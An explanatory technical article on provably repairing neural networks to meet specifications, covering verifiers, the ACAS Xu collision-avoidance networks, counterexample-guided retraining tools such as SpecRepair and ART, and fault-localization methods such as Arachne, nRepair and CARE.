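# Provable repair of neural networks to satisfy global specifications

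## What it means to repair a network provably

Provable repair means changing a trained neural network so that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, with a mathematical proof that it does, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The subject lies between machine learning and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so a fault can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. The usual remedy is more training. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) list four problems with retraining: the original data may be private or lost, the process can take days or weeks, the new network may have faults that the old one lacked, and a failed attempt does not show that other training settings would also fail.

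### Networks made of straight pieces

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Repair changes the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases.

A network with one input x, running from 0 to 2, and two hidden units is enough to show most of the ideas:

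a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = b − a

This network is a simplified version of an example in Sotoudeh and Thakur. When x is between 0 and 1, unit b outputs zero and y = −x. When x is between 1 and 2, both units are on and y = (x − 1) − x = −1. So y(0.5) = −0.5 and y(1.5) = −1. These two intervals are the network's linear regions. Within each region, the same hidden units are on, so the whole network is one linear function.

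The claim that y stays between −1.2 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5 covers infinitely many inputs, but it can be proved by checking three. A straight line over an interval reaches its highest and lowest values at the ends, so it is enough to check the ends of the pieces, at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The outputs there are −0.5, −1 and −1, which are all within the bounds, so the claim holds for the whole interval. A stricter claim, that y stays between −0.8 and −0.4, fails at x = 1. With more than one input variable, each region is a flat-sided body (a polytope), and its corners are checked instead of end points.

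Testing without knowledge of the pieces cannot settle such a claim, however many tests there are. Suppose the small network had three more hidden units, which add to its output

100 × (ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.71) + ReLU(x − 0.72)).

This sum is zero except between 0.7 and 0.72, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. Someone who tests both networks at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2 will get the same outputs from each. A finer grid would catch this spike but could still miss a narrower one.

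Corners are a problem because there can be so many of them. A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, though most never occur. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, splits a unit into on and off cases only when it has to. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, the states of all the others followed.

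### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a claim about a network. It returns a proof that the claim holds, a counterexample (an input for which the claim is false), or no answer if it runs out of time.

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values for all inputs in a region at once. In the small network, with x from 0.5 to 1.5, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 0.5, so y = b − a must lie between −1.5 and 0. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays between −1.2 and −0.4. The true range is −1 to −0.5, and the bounds are wider because they treat a and b as if they could vary separately. The verifier can remove the looseness here by splitting the region at x = 1 and carrying formulas in x instead of numbers, so that on the right half (x − 1) − x cancels to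 exactly −1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the competition combine these techniques on graphics processors.

### Points, polytopes and whole domains

A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A network N meets the specification if N(x) is in Y for every x in X. Specifications differ mainly in how large X is.

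A point specification covers finitely many inputs, such as a hundred misclassified photographs with their correct labels. A polytope specification covers every input in one or more flat-sided regions, which can be very thin. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur use straight lines from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the same image under fog, and require the network to give the right digit at every point on the line. Each line contains infinitely many images but has only one dimension, in a space of 784 dimensions.

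A global specification covers the whole input domain, and a single input is often not enough to show that a network violates it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains why using the example of robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Near a photograph whose label is known, one misclassified neighbour is a counterexample. Over the whole domain there is no such reference label, so a counterexample has to be a pair of nearby inputs with different answers. Requiring the same class for every two nearby inputs is too strict, however, because a chain of small steps would then force the same class on every input. Boetius and Leue therefore limit how much the scores may change between nearby inputs, or add an extra class for inputs near a decision boundary.

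The small network is monotone, since its output never rises as x rises, but it violates a specification that the output change by at most half as much as the input. The inputs 0 and 1 form a counterexample because their outputs, 0 and −1, differ by 1. Neither input is wrong by itself. Fairness has the same form when it requires equal treatment of two people who differ only in, for example, sex. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs networks for that kind of requirement.

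A verifier can check a pair of inputs by running two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of hidden units and requires searching the whole input domain, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### The repair problem

Write θ for the parameters of the faulty network and θ′ for the new ones. The repair problem is then

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to N(x; θ′) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X,

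where ‖θ′ − θ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance the sum of all the absolute changes or the largest single one. Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, allow any cost in place of this distance, such as the error on a data set. They also point out what makes the problem unusual: when X is a region, there are infinitely many constraints. Even with finitely many, repair is hard in general, and Sotoudeh and Thakur note that changing a single layer is already an NP-hard problem.

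The small network is easy to repair by hand. Take the claim it violates, that y stays between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5, and allow changes only to the two output weights, so that y = q·b − p·a with p = q = 1 at the start. These weights do not move the boundary between the pieces, so the same three inputs decide the matter:

- At x = 0.5 the output is −0.5p, so p must be between 0.8 and 1.6.
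- At x = 1 it is −p, so p must be between 0.4 and 0.8.
- At x = 1.5 it is 0.5q − 1.5p. With p = 0.8, any q from 0.8 to 1.6 will do.

So p has to be exactly 0.8, and q can stay at 1. The total change is 0.2, and no smaller change to the output weights works.

A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the specification. It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists among the changes it allows. If only q may change in the example, then y(1) = −1 for every q, so a complete method will report that there is no repair. A repair is minimal if no smaller allowed change would meet the specification. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove soundness, completeness and minimality for changes to one chosen layer of a slightly generalised network. Their method returns the smallest repair to that layer or shows that none exists. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality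 Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, a method that adds small patch networks, and proves that it always finds a solution.

A repair that changes the parameters as little as possible can still change the network's behaviour more than necessary. The repair above moves the output at x = 2, which is outside the specification, from −1 to −0.6. Another repair keeps the output weights and changes the bias of unit b, so that b = ReLU(x − 0.8). The output then falls to −0.8 and stays there. This change also has size 0.2, but it alters nothing below x = 0.8 and moves y(2) by only 0.2. Locality is the degree to which the repaired network behaves as before outside the repaired region.

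Sotoudeh and Thakur define three more measures that recur in experiments. The repair set is the specification given to the method, and efficacy is the share of it that the repaired network gets right. Any network returned by a sound method has 100% efficacy, so efficacy does not measure how good the repair is otherwise. Generalization is the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repair set but are not in it. Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on inputs unlike the repair set. In the fog experiment, the lines are the repair set, generalization is measured on 10,000 foggy test images, and drawdown is measured on the same images without fog. Generalization and drawdown are ordinary test scores that the proof does not cover.

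### ACAS Xu

The networks that appear most often in this literature come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells an aircraft whether and how to turn when another comes near. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues describe how its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

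Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

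Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties for the network to satisfy. Properties 3 and 4, for example, forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Most of their checks succeeded, with two notable exceptions.

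Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A repair method would still have changed all 35 to satisfy the property, since its proof shows only that a network meets the specification as written, not that the specification is right.

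The network's violation of property 8 was a real fault. The property says that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should advise "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the lookup table. The plan in 2017 was to retrain the network.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

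That search for a property 8 counterexample took about eleven hours, and the check of property 7 timed out. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each combination of network and property, on newer hardware. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 combinations, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Across the competition's main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding model.

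| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Claim | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (controllers) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety over the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness around one image | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | Robustness around one image | 177 of 200 |
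| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | Robustness around one image | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness around one image | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet every claim about it was proved, partly because some of those claims let only one pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases that a simple method can prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result should be treated with some caution because the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, and this benchmark has few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

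Provable repair is further off for language. The safeNLP benchmark uses classifiers of about 4,000 parameters whose input is a 30-number summary of a sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the summary.

Tools can check claims about a whole domain for small networks. In a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample to every claim.

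Verifiers also give wrong answers, because they calculate with rounded numbers while the theorems assume exact ones, and because they have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to supply a proof when it claims that a property holds.

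## Retraining on counterexamples with a verifier in the loop, from 2018

The obvious way to fix a network that fails on some inputs is to add those inputs, with the right labels, to the training data and retrain. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, made this a systematic procedure and tried it on squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images. They wrote a program that pastes up to three cars onto a road background, choosing from 36 car models and 35 backgrounds, and varies the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the program places the cars, it can label every picture correctly. It generates pictures until squeezeDet has failed on enough of them. Half of these failures go into the training set and the other half are used for testing.

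Before retraining, squeezeDet's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cars it finds) were both about 98% on ordinary pictures from the same program. On randomly drawn counterexamples, its precision was 62% and its recall was 74%. Retraining with 750 counterexamples raised these to 76% and 87%, measured on counterexamples outside the training set. Conventional augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs the existing pictures, raised them only to 69% and 81%.

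Retraining helps but leaves some failures, so Dreossi and colleagues repeated the procedure to see whether they could reach a network without counterexamples. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and each produced a new set of failures. They stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They call the growing difficulty an "informal, empirical measure" of assurance, which is fair because an unfinished search does not prove that no counterexamples remain. Sampled pictures can miss a narrow fault, just as the grid of test inputs missed the spike between 0.7 and 0.72 in the earlier example. Training on a counterexample also does not guarantee the right answer on that counterexample, since training only lowers an average error. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, adopted the scheme, and plain retraining on failures later served as a baseline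 for Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair by linear programming.

### Putting a verifier in the loop

If a verifier replaces the random search, the end of the procedure means something. Boetius and colleagues list versions of this idea going back to 2010. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves that the network meets the specification, return the network.
2. Otherwise, collect one or more counterexamples.
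3. Retrain, with a penalty in the training loss for every counterexample on which the network still violates the specification.
4. Go back to step 1.

The penalty is based on a satisfaction function f, which measures how badly an output violates the specification. It is zero or positive for acceptable outputs and negative for all others. For the requirement that y stay between −0.8 and −0.4, one can use f(y) = min(y + 0.8, −0.4 − y), so an output of −1 scores −0.2. The minimum combines conditions joined by "and", and the maximum combines those joined by "or". For property 2 of ACAS Xu, under which "clear of conflict" must never have the highest (worst) score, f is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict".

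The small network from the previous section shows why one round may not be enough. Its output is y = q·b − p·a with p = q = 1, and only p and q may change. The output is −1 from x = 1 to x = 1.5, so the verifier may return any of these points. If it returns x = 1.5, the smallest change that raises y(1.5) to −0.8 lowers p to about 0.867. But y(1) is then −0.867, which is still too low. The second run of the verifier returns x = 1, retraining lowers p to 0.8, and the third run proves the specification. This is the same repair found by hand.

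### SpecRepair

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, built a tool around this loop. Given counterexamples x₁, …, xₙ, it minimises

L(θ) + μ₁·max(0, −f(N(x₁; θ))) + … + μₙ·max(0, −f(N(xₙ; θ))),

where L is the network's original training loss. Each penalty term is zero once the network handles that counterexample correctly. The weights μ start at 1, and after each round of training SpecRepair doubles the weight of every counterexample that still fails.

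The doubling matters even in the small network. If L is |p − 1| + |q − 1| and x = 1 is the only counterexample, the violation is p − 0.8, so lowering p by 0.1 adds 0.1 to L and removes 0.1·μ from the penalty. With μ = 1 these cancel, and changing p gains nothing. With μ = 2, the minimum is at p = 0.8.

Because verification is slow, SpecRepair first uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for counterexamples, which are inputs at which f is negative. It runs the verifier, ERAN, only when the optimiser finds none. If ERAN finds a counterexample, the loop resumes, but one run of ERAN is usually enough.

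Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu and on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For images, the specification required the network to classify one given image correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.03. The ACAS Xu training data is not public, so they sampled random inputs and used the original network's outputs as labels. Accuracy for ACAS Xu therefore means agreement with the original network.

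They compared SpecRepair with three other tools. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but does not verify the result. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. Minimal modification uses a verifier to compute new weights directly. The table omits minimal modification because it ran out of time on every ACAS Xu case, and they did not run it on the images because its verifier failed to produce counterexamples. They used ERAN to check the repaired networks from the other tools.

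| Task | Tool | Repairs proved | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| ACAS Xu | nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| ACAS Xu | DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| MNIST | SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| MNIST | DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecRepair | 88 of 100 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
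| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 of 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

The ACAS Xu result has limited practical use because all 28 successes concern property 2, whose violations turned out to be acceptable in practice. SpecRepair ran out of time after three hours on property 8, whose violation is a real fault. It also ran out of time on a combination of five properties for the same network, and ERAN's check of the repair for property 7 was inconclusive. None of the other tools repaired these three cases.

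One of the 28 repaired networks agrees with the original on only 14.5% of the test inputs, although its scores changed by just 0.15 on average. This may be because its best scores are often nearly tied, so a tiny shift changes the advice. ERAN's proof is as valid for this network as for the other 27.

Each MNIST repair made the network robust around only a single image, yet median test accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. When SpecRepair repaired the network for ten images at once, median accuracy fell to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%, probably because the original network was not fully trained and the repair trained it further.

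### Training on regions instead of points

SpecRepair penalises violations at single points and relies on a verifier to check the inputs between them. *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) instead computes its loss over whole regions. It uses bound propagation to enclose every output the network can produce on a region, and the loss is the distance from the worst output within those bounds to the nearest acceptable output. If the loss is zero on every region, the bounds prove the specification, so ART does not need a separate verifier.

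Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a driving monitor that has two inputs, an object's closing speed and its angle. Whenever the object is in front of the car and not moving away, the score for "report" must be higher than the score for "ignore". Simple bounds over all such inputs put "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. The bounds therefore allow "ignore" to exceed "report" by as much as 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875.

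No real input produces a lead that large. Halving the region along both inputs reduces the worst lead in any of the four quarters to 9.125, so at least 2.75 of the original figure was due to loose bounds. Training against the larger figure would change the weights to remove a violation that does not exist. ART therefore alternates between training the weights and splitting the regions with the largest loss. In this example, the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with 76 regions.

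ART produced provably correct versions of all 36 ACAS Xu networks with known violations, in about 69 seconds each. Without splitting, it succeeded on 34. Lin and colleagues trained each network on all the properties that apply to it, so this should have removed the property 8 fault.

The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 96.1% of test inputs on average, compared with SpecRepair's median of 99.5% on a different sample. Lin and colleagues also ran ART on the nine networks that already met their properties, and agreement there was about the same, 96.3%. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the training itself, which does nothing to keep the weights close to their starting values, rather than from removing the faults.

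Lin and colleagues also tried the counterexample loop. They used counterexamples from a verifier to retrain eight networks, chosen to cover all ten properties. Most of the networks still violated their specifications when progress stopped after 20 passes through the data. SpecRepair's later success shows that the loop can do better on property 2 than this result suggested, but the two papers' findings are consistent for the harder properties.

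ART can also stop improving before it proves every property, as it did after proving 481 of the 500 robustness properties in a benchmark for a network that predicts vehicle collisions. An earlier network for the same task satisfied 328 but was more accurate, at 99.9% against 96.8% for ART's network. Splitting the input space is also practical only for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

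### Does the loop have to stop?

Tools like SpecRepair often finish, but until 2023 there was no theory of whether they must. Boetius and colleagues studied an idealised version of the loop. After k rounds it has k counterexamples and solves

minimise J(θ) subject to f(N(xᵢ; θ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, k,

where J is the chosen cost. The verifier then finds the input in X with the lowest f, which is the worst violation. If f is negative there, this input becomes constraint k + 1. The full repair problem, with its infinitely many constraints, is a robust optimisation problem. The loop replaces the infinite list with a finite one that grows.

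Whenever the idealised loop stops, its result is therefore optimal. The final parameters have the lowest objective value among all those that satisfy the finite list, and every true repair also satisfies that list, so no true repair can have a lower value. This is why the loop found the smallest repair in the worked example. If each round finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem. SpecRepair has neither guarantee, because it trains by gradient descent and may stop short of any minimum. Its objective is also the training loss, so even a perfect run would not give the smallest weight change.

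Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for some simple models. Suppose that f is linear in the input, as in linear regression, and that X is a polytope. A linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, so every worst violation is at one of finitely many corners. The verifier must eventually return a corner that it has returned before. The current parameters already satisfy the constraint for that corner, so f is not negative there. Since f is lowest at that corner, the specification holds on all of X and the loop stops.

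The same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit when X is a box. Such a unit is monotone in each input, so from any worst point one can reach a corner by moving along each axis in turn without increasing f. The proof assumes that the verifier returns corners when several points are equally bad.

The argument fails for a whole network because the worst violation may be anywhere inside X and may move when the weights change. In the worked example, only the output weights could change, so the bend stayed at x = 1 and there were only three points to consider. If the bias of unit b could also change, the bend would move, and there would be no finite list of points to consider.

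### A loop that never ends

Boetius and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loop runs forever. Its simplest form has one parameter θ, one input x that can be any real number, and two outputs:

y₁ = ReLU(−θ), y₂ = ReLU(θ − x).

The specification is that y₁ + y₂ is at least 1 for every x, and the cost is y₁. A repair exists at θ = −1, where y₁ is always 1, so the specification holds at a cost of 1.

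The loop never finds the solution at θ = −1. It starts without constraints, so it picks some θ of zero or more, say θ = 0, where the cost is zero. Both outputs are then zero for every x ≥ 0, and the verifier returns one of these points, say x = 5. The lowest-cost fix for this counterexample is to raise θ to 6 or more, which makes y₂ at least 1 at x = 5 and keeps the cost at zero. But every x from the new θ upwards is still a counterexample. Each round raises θ by at least 1, moving it further from −1.

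The construction depends on x having no upper limit. If x could not exceed 10, then θ = 11 would meet the specification with no penalty, and the loop would reach that value after at most eleven retrainings. Specifications used in practice, such as those for ACAS Xu and image robustness, cover bounded inputs. For networks with bounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop stops nor find a case where it does not.

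The proofs above assume that the verifier returns the worst violation, but most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. A second construction is closer to practice because it drops this assumption. Let N(x) = θ − x for x from 0 to 1, require the output to be at least zero, and let the cost be |θ|. The solution is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1 immediately, and one retraining is enough. A verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each retraining raises θ just enough to fix the latest point, so θ never passes 1/2. The loop can therefore run forever, even for a linear model on a bounded interval.

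### Worst violations, first violations and falsifiers

This second construction raised the question of whether ordinary verifiers are good enough for repair. Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN to either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one, and ran SpecRepair's retraining with both versions. They reported that using the worst violations led to fewer rounds in 79% of the ACAS Xu cases and 56% of the MNIST cases. But finding them took so long that stopping early was faster overall in 97% and 86% of cases, respectively.

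With early stopping, the loop repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2, with a median accuracy of 99.5%. With worst violations, it repaired 28 within the three-hour limit. The network that ended at 14.5% accuracy in the earlier SpecRepair test now reached 99.5%, but it fell to 14.5% again when SpecRepair's own search supplied the counterexamples. Some repairs on other benchmarks failed because time ran out or because retraining could not remove the counterexamples. No run took unusually many rounds, so the endless sequence did not appear in practice.

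A falsifier searches for counterexamples quickly but cannot prove that there are none. It can handle the early rounds of the loop and leave the proof to the verifier. One falsifier, BIM, follows the gradient of f downwards from ten random starting points. In tests on repairing an MNIST network to be robust around 25 images at a time, BIM was about ten times faster than the verifier, and repair was fastest with BIM in 70% of 50 cases. In another 26%, the early-stopping verifier alone was faster.

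The advantage depends on the network. On ACAS Xu, BIM found no counterexamples, while SpecRepair's search found them about ten times faster than the verifier. The repair as a whole sped up by less, because the search's counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds and the final proof sometimes took longer.

### An exact repair for linear regression

For linear regression, the proof that the loop stops also implies that the loop is unnecessary. If the worst violation is always at a corner, one can write down every corner's constraints at the start and solve the problem once.

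Boetius and colleagues applied this to learned database indexes, in which a model predicts the position of a key in a sorted list. In their tests, the list held 190,000 numbers, and a small network passed each key to one of ten linear models. The specification limits the error to 100 or 150 positions for every key in an interval, including keys that are not in the list. Each linear model has a single input, so only the two ends of an interval need checking. Repair minimises the squared prediction error under linear constraints, which is a quadratic program that standard software solves exactly.

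| Method | Limit of 100 positions | Limit of 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (adds counterexamples to the data and refits) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

The figures are the shares of 100 models that meet the specification after attempted repair, including some that already met it. The quadratic program fails only when no repair exists, apart from a small margin for rounding, so 72% is the most that any method could achieve with these models. SpecRepair therefore missed some available repairs, although it was limited to two rounds here. Ouroboros, which works much like the 2018 augmentation scheme, missed more than half of the available repairs with up to five rounds.

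### Soundness without a promise of success

The loop is sound: if it stops because the verifier has proved the specification, the network meets it, provided that the verifier is correct. It is not complete, because a run that ends at a time limit does not show whether a repair exists. The failed retraining that Sotoudeh and Thakur complained about has the same limitation.

Faster verifiers have shortened each round but do not limit the number of rounds. These loops are still used as baselines, for instance in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), where they were slower than the proposed method and changed behaviour more.

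*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) avoids retraining for ACAS Xu and a related system for vertical manoeuvres. A program divides the input space into boxes and tries to confirm that the network satisfies a correctness property in each. Where it can't, it stores the corresponding entries of the original lookup table. The system then checks the stored boxes first and uses the network only if the input is in none of them. The method doesn't depend on training converging, but the stored entries take up memory, in an amount that depends on the network's architecture. It also needs a trusted table to copy from, which is available for ACAS Xu because the networks were a way to compress one, but not for an image classifier.

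## Finding the neurons and weights responsible for a fault, from 2019

Retraining can change every weight in a network, even when only a few inputs are wrong, and it lowered the accuracy of SpecRepair's MNIST networks. Localization means looking for the few weights or neurons responsible for a fault, so that a repair can change only those. The repair then has fewer variables to solve for and may disturb less of the network's other behaviour. Having fewer variables matters most for methods that search by trial and error because, as *NeuRecover* (2022) notes, adjusting tens of thousands of weights at once in this way takes a great deal of computation. Later work applies the same idea to transformer classifiers, in the tool RepTran, and to locating facts in language models.

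### Gradients and activations: Arachne

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, took the idea from tools that repair ordinary programs, which look for the faulty lines first. Their tool, Arachne, considers only the weights leading into the output layer, because they expected changes to earlier layers to have wider effects. It gives each weight two scores:

- The gradient, which is how fast the error on the faulty input changes as the weight changes.
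- The forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the value of the neuron that feeds it.

In the small network from earlier, y = q·b − p·a with p = q = 1, and the error is the distance by which y falls below −0.8. At x = 1.5, a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. The gradients for p and q have sizes 1.5 and 0.5, and so do the forward impacts. Both scores are higher for p, the weight that the repair by hand changed.

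In larger networks, the two scores can rank weights differently. Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each faulty input, and then drops any weight that scores lower than another on both. With five faulty inputs, this left about five weights on average.

Arachne then looks for new values by particle swarm optimisation. It keeps 100 candidates, each a list of values for the chosen weights. In every round, each candidate moves towards the best list it has found so far and the best list that any candidate has found, with some randomness. Arachne rates a candidate by

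(N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1),

where N_patched is the number of faulty inputs it corrects, N_intact is the number of 200 correctly handled inputs that stay correct, and L_neg and L_pos are the network's losses on the two groups.

Sohn and colleagues stopped training three image classifiers early so that they would make many mistakes. Given one misclassified image, Arachne corrected it in 20% of runs on clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. They also gave it five images of cats that the CIFAR-10 network had mistaken for dogs. After the repair, the network made this error 21% less often on test images but mistook more dogs for cats. Arachne corrected about 106 test images and broke 98 that had been classified correctly, while retraining on the same inputs corrected 549 and broke 452. Arachne broke fewer images because it changed fewer predictions,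 but it broke slightly more for each one it corrected. About half of the images it broke were dogs, so its damage was more concentrated than that of retraining.

### A verifier in the search: nRepair

Arachne does not prove anything about its result. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, combined localization with a verifier. Their tool is nRepair, one of the baselines in the SpecRepair tests, and it works like this:

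1. Run DeepPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation, on the input region. If it proves the specification, keep the original network there.
2. Otherwise, halve the region and treat each half separately, until no further split is possible.
3. In a region that still fails, find a counterexample and compute the gradient of a violation loss with respect to each neuron's output. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, this loss is e^y₁ / (e^y₁ + … + e^y₅), where y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict".
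4. Take the neuron with the largest gradient g and replace its output z with the constant z − η·g, where η is a step size. Run the verifier again, and if the proof fails, compute new gradients and change another neuron or the same one again.

Repairing one neuron may not be enough. For x from 1 to 1.5 in the small network, a and b each vary by 0.5. If only one of them is made constant, y still varies by 0.5, but y must stay between −0.8 and −0.4, a range of only 0.4. Making both constant, for example at a = 0.9 and b = 0.25, gives y = −0.65 throughout.

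Each modified copy handles only its own region, so behaviour outside the specification does not change. The copies made the repaired ACAS Xu networks 2 to about 20 times larger than the originals. nRepair proved every region correct in 32 of 36 repair tasks, including the one for the property 8 fault, and changed about three neurons per region. For property 7, it repaired 9 of 11 regions.

Dong and colleagues report that the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of test inputs. They took these inputs from the specified region and kept only those the original network handled correctly. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured agreement about ten percentage points lower on their own random inputs.

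Dong and colleagues also tried using each modified copy for all images instead of only those in the region it was made for. In the smallest MNIST network, which has 300 hidden neurons, a repair changed about three neurons and the copies kept 99% of the original accuracy. In the largest, which has 700, a repair changed about 14 neurons, or 2%, and the copies kept only 66%. nRepair avoids this loss by using each copy only in its own region.

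### Activation patterns as a specification: NNrepair

A label specifies the correct output but not what a hidden layer should do. NNrepair (2021) specifies the latter with rules about which neurons are on. It gets these rules from a tool called Prophecy. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the tool and its uses. The tool records the neurons of one layer on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each branch that ends in a single answer becomes a rule that the network gives that answer when certain neurons are on and others are off. In the small network, for example, "b is on" implies that y = −1.

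NNrepair uses such rules as an oracle, a source of correct behaviour to compare against. It marks suspicious neurons and the connections leading into them, and adds an unknown correction δ to each. It then runs the network on correct and faulty inputs, recording the affected values as formulas in the δs. A constraint solver looks for values of δ that satisfy the resulting repair constraints. Because these constraints come from individual inputs, solving them does not by itself prove anything about a region of inputs.

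The rules are also only guesses from data until a verifier proves them. Gopinath and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 within a box around the 4,332 training images that the rule covers. For a rule about the digit 2, Marabou excluded six of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on the other three.

### Holding a neuron fixed: CARE

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may say little about a large one. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, score a neuron by intervening on it. Their tool, CARE, holds the neuron's output h at a value β, runs the network on sampled inputs and averages a measure v of the bad behaviour:

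score = E[v | do(h = β)].

The "do" means that CARE sets the value directly instead of relying on inputs that happen to produce it. For fairness, v is the difference in score between two people who differ only in a protected attribute. For a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker, v is the score for that answer.

In the small network, y falls 0.2 below the lower limit for every x from 1 to 1.5. Holding b at 0 raises the average violation to 0.45, while holding it at 0.5 reduces it to 0.04. The score therefore depends on β as well as on the neuron.

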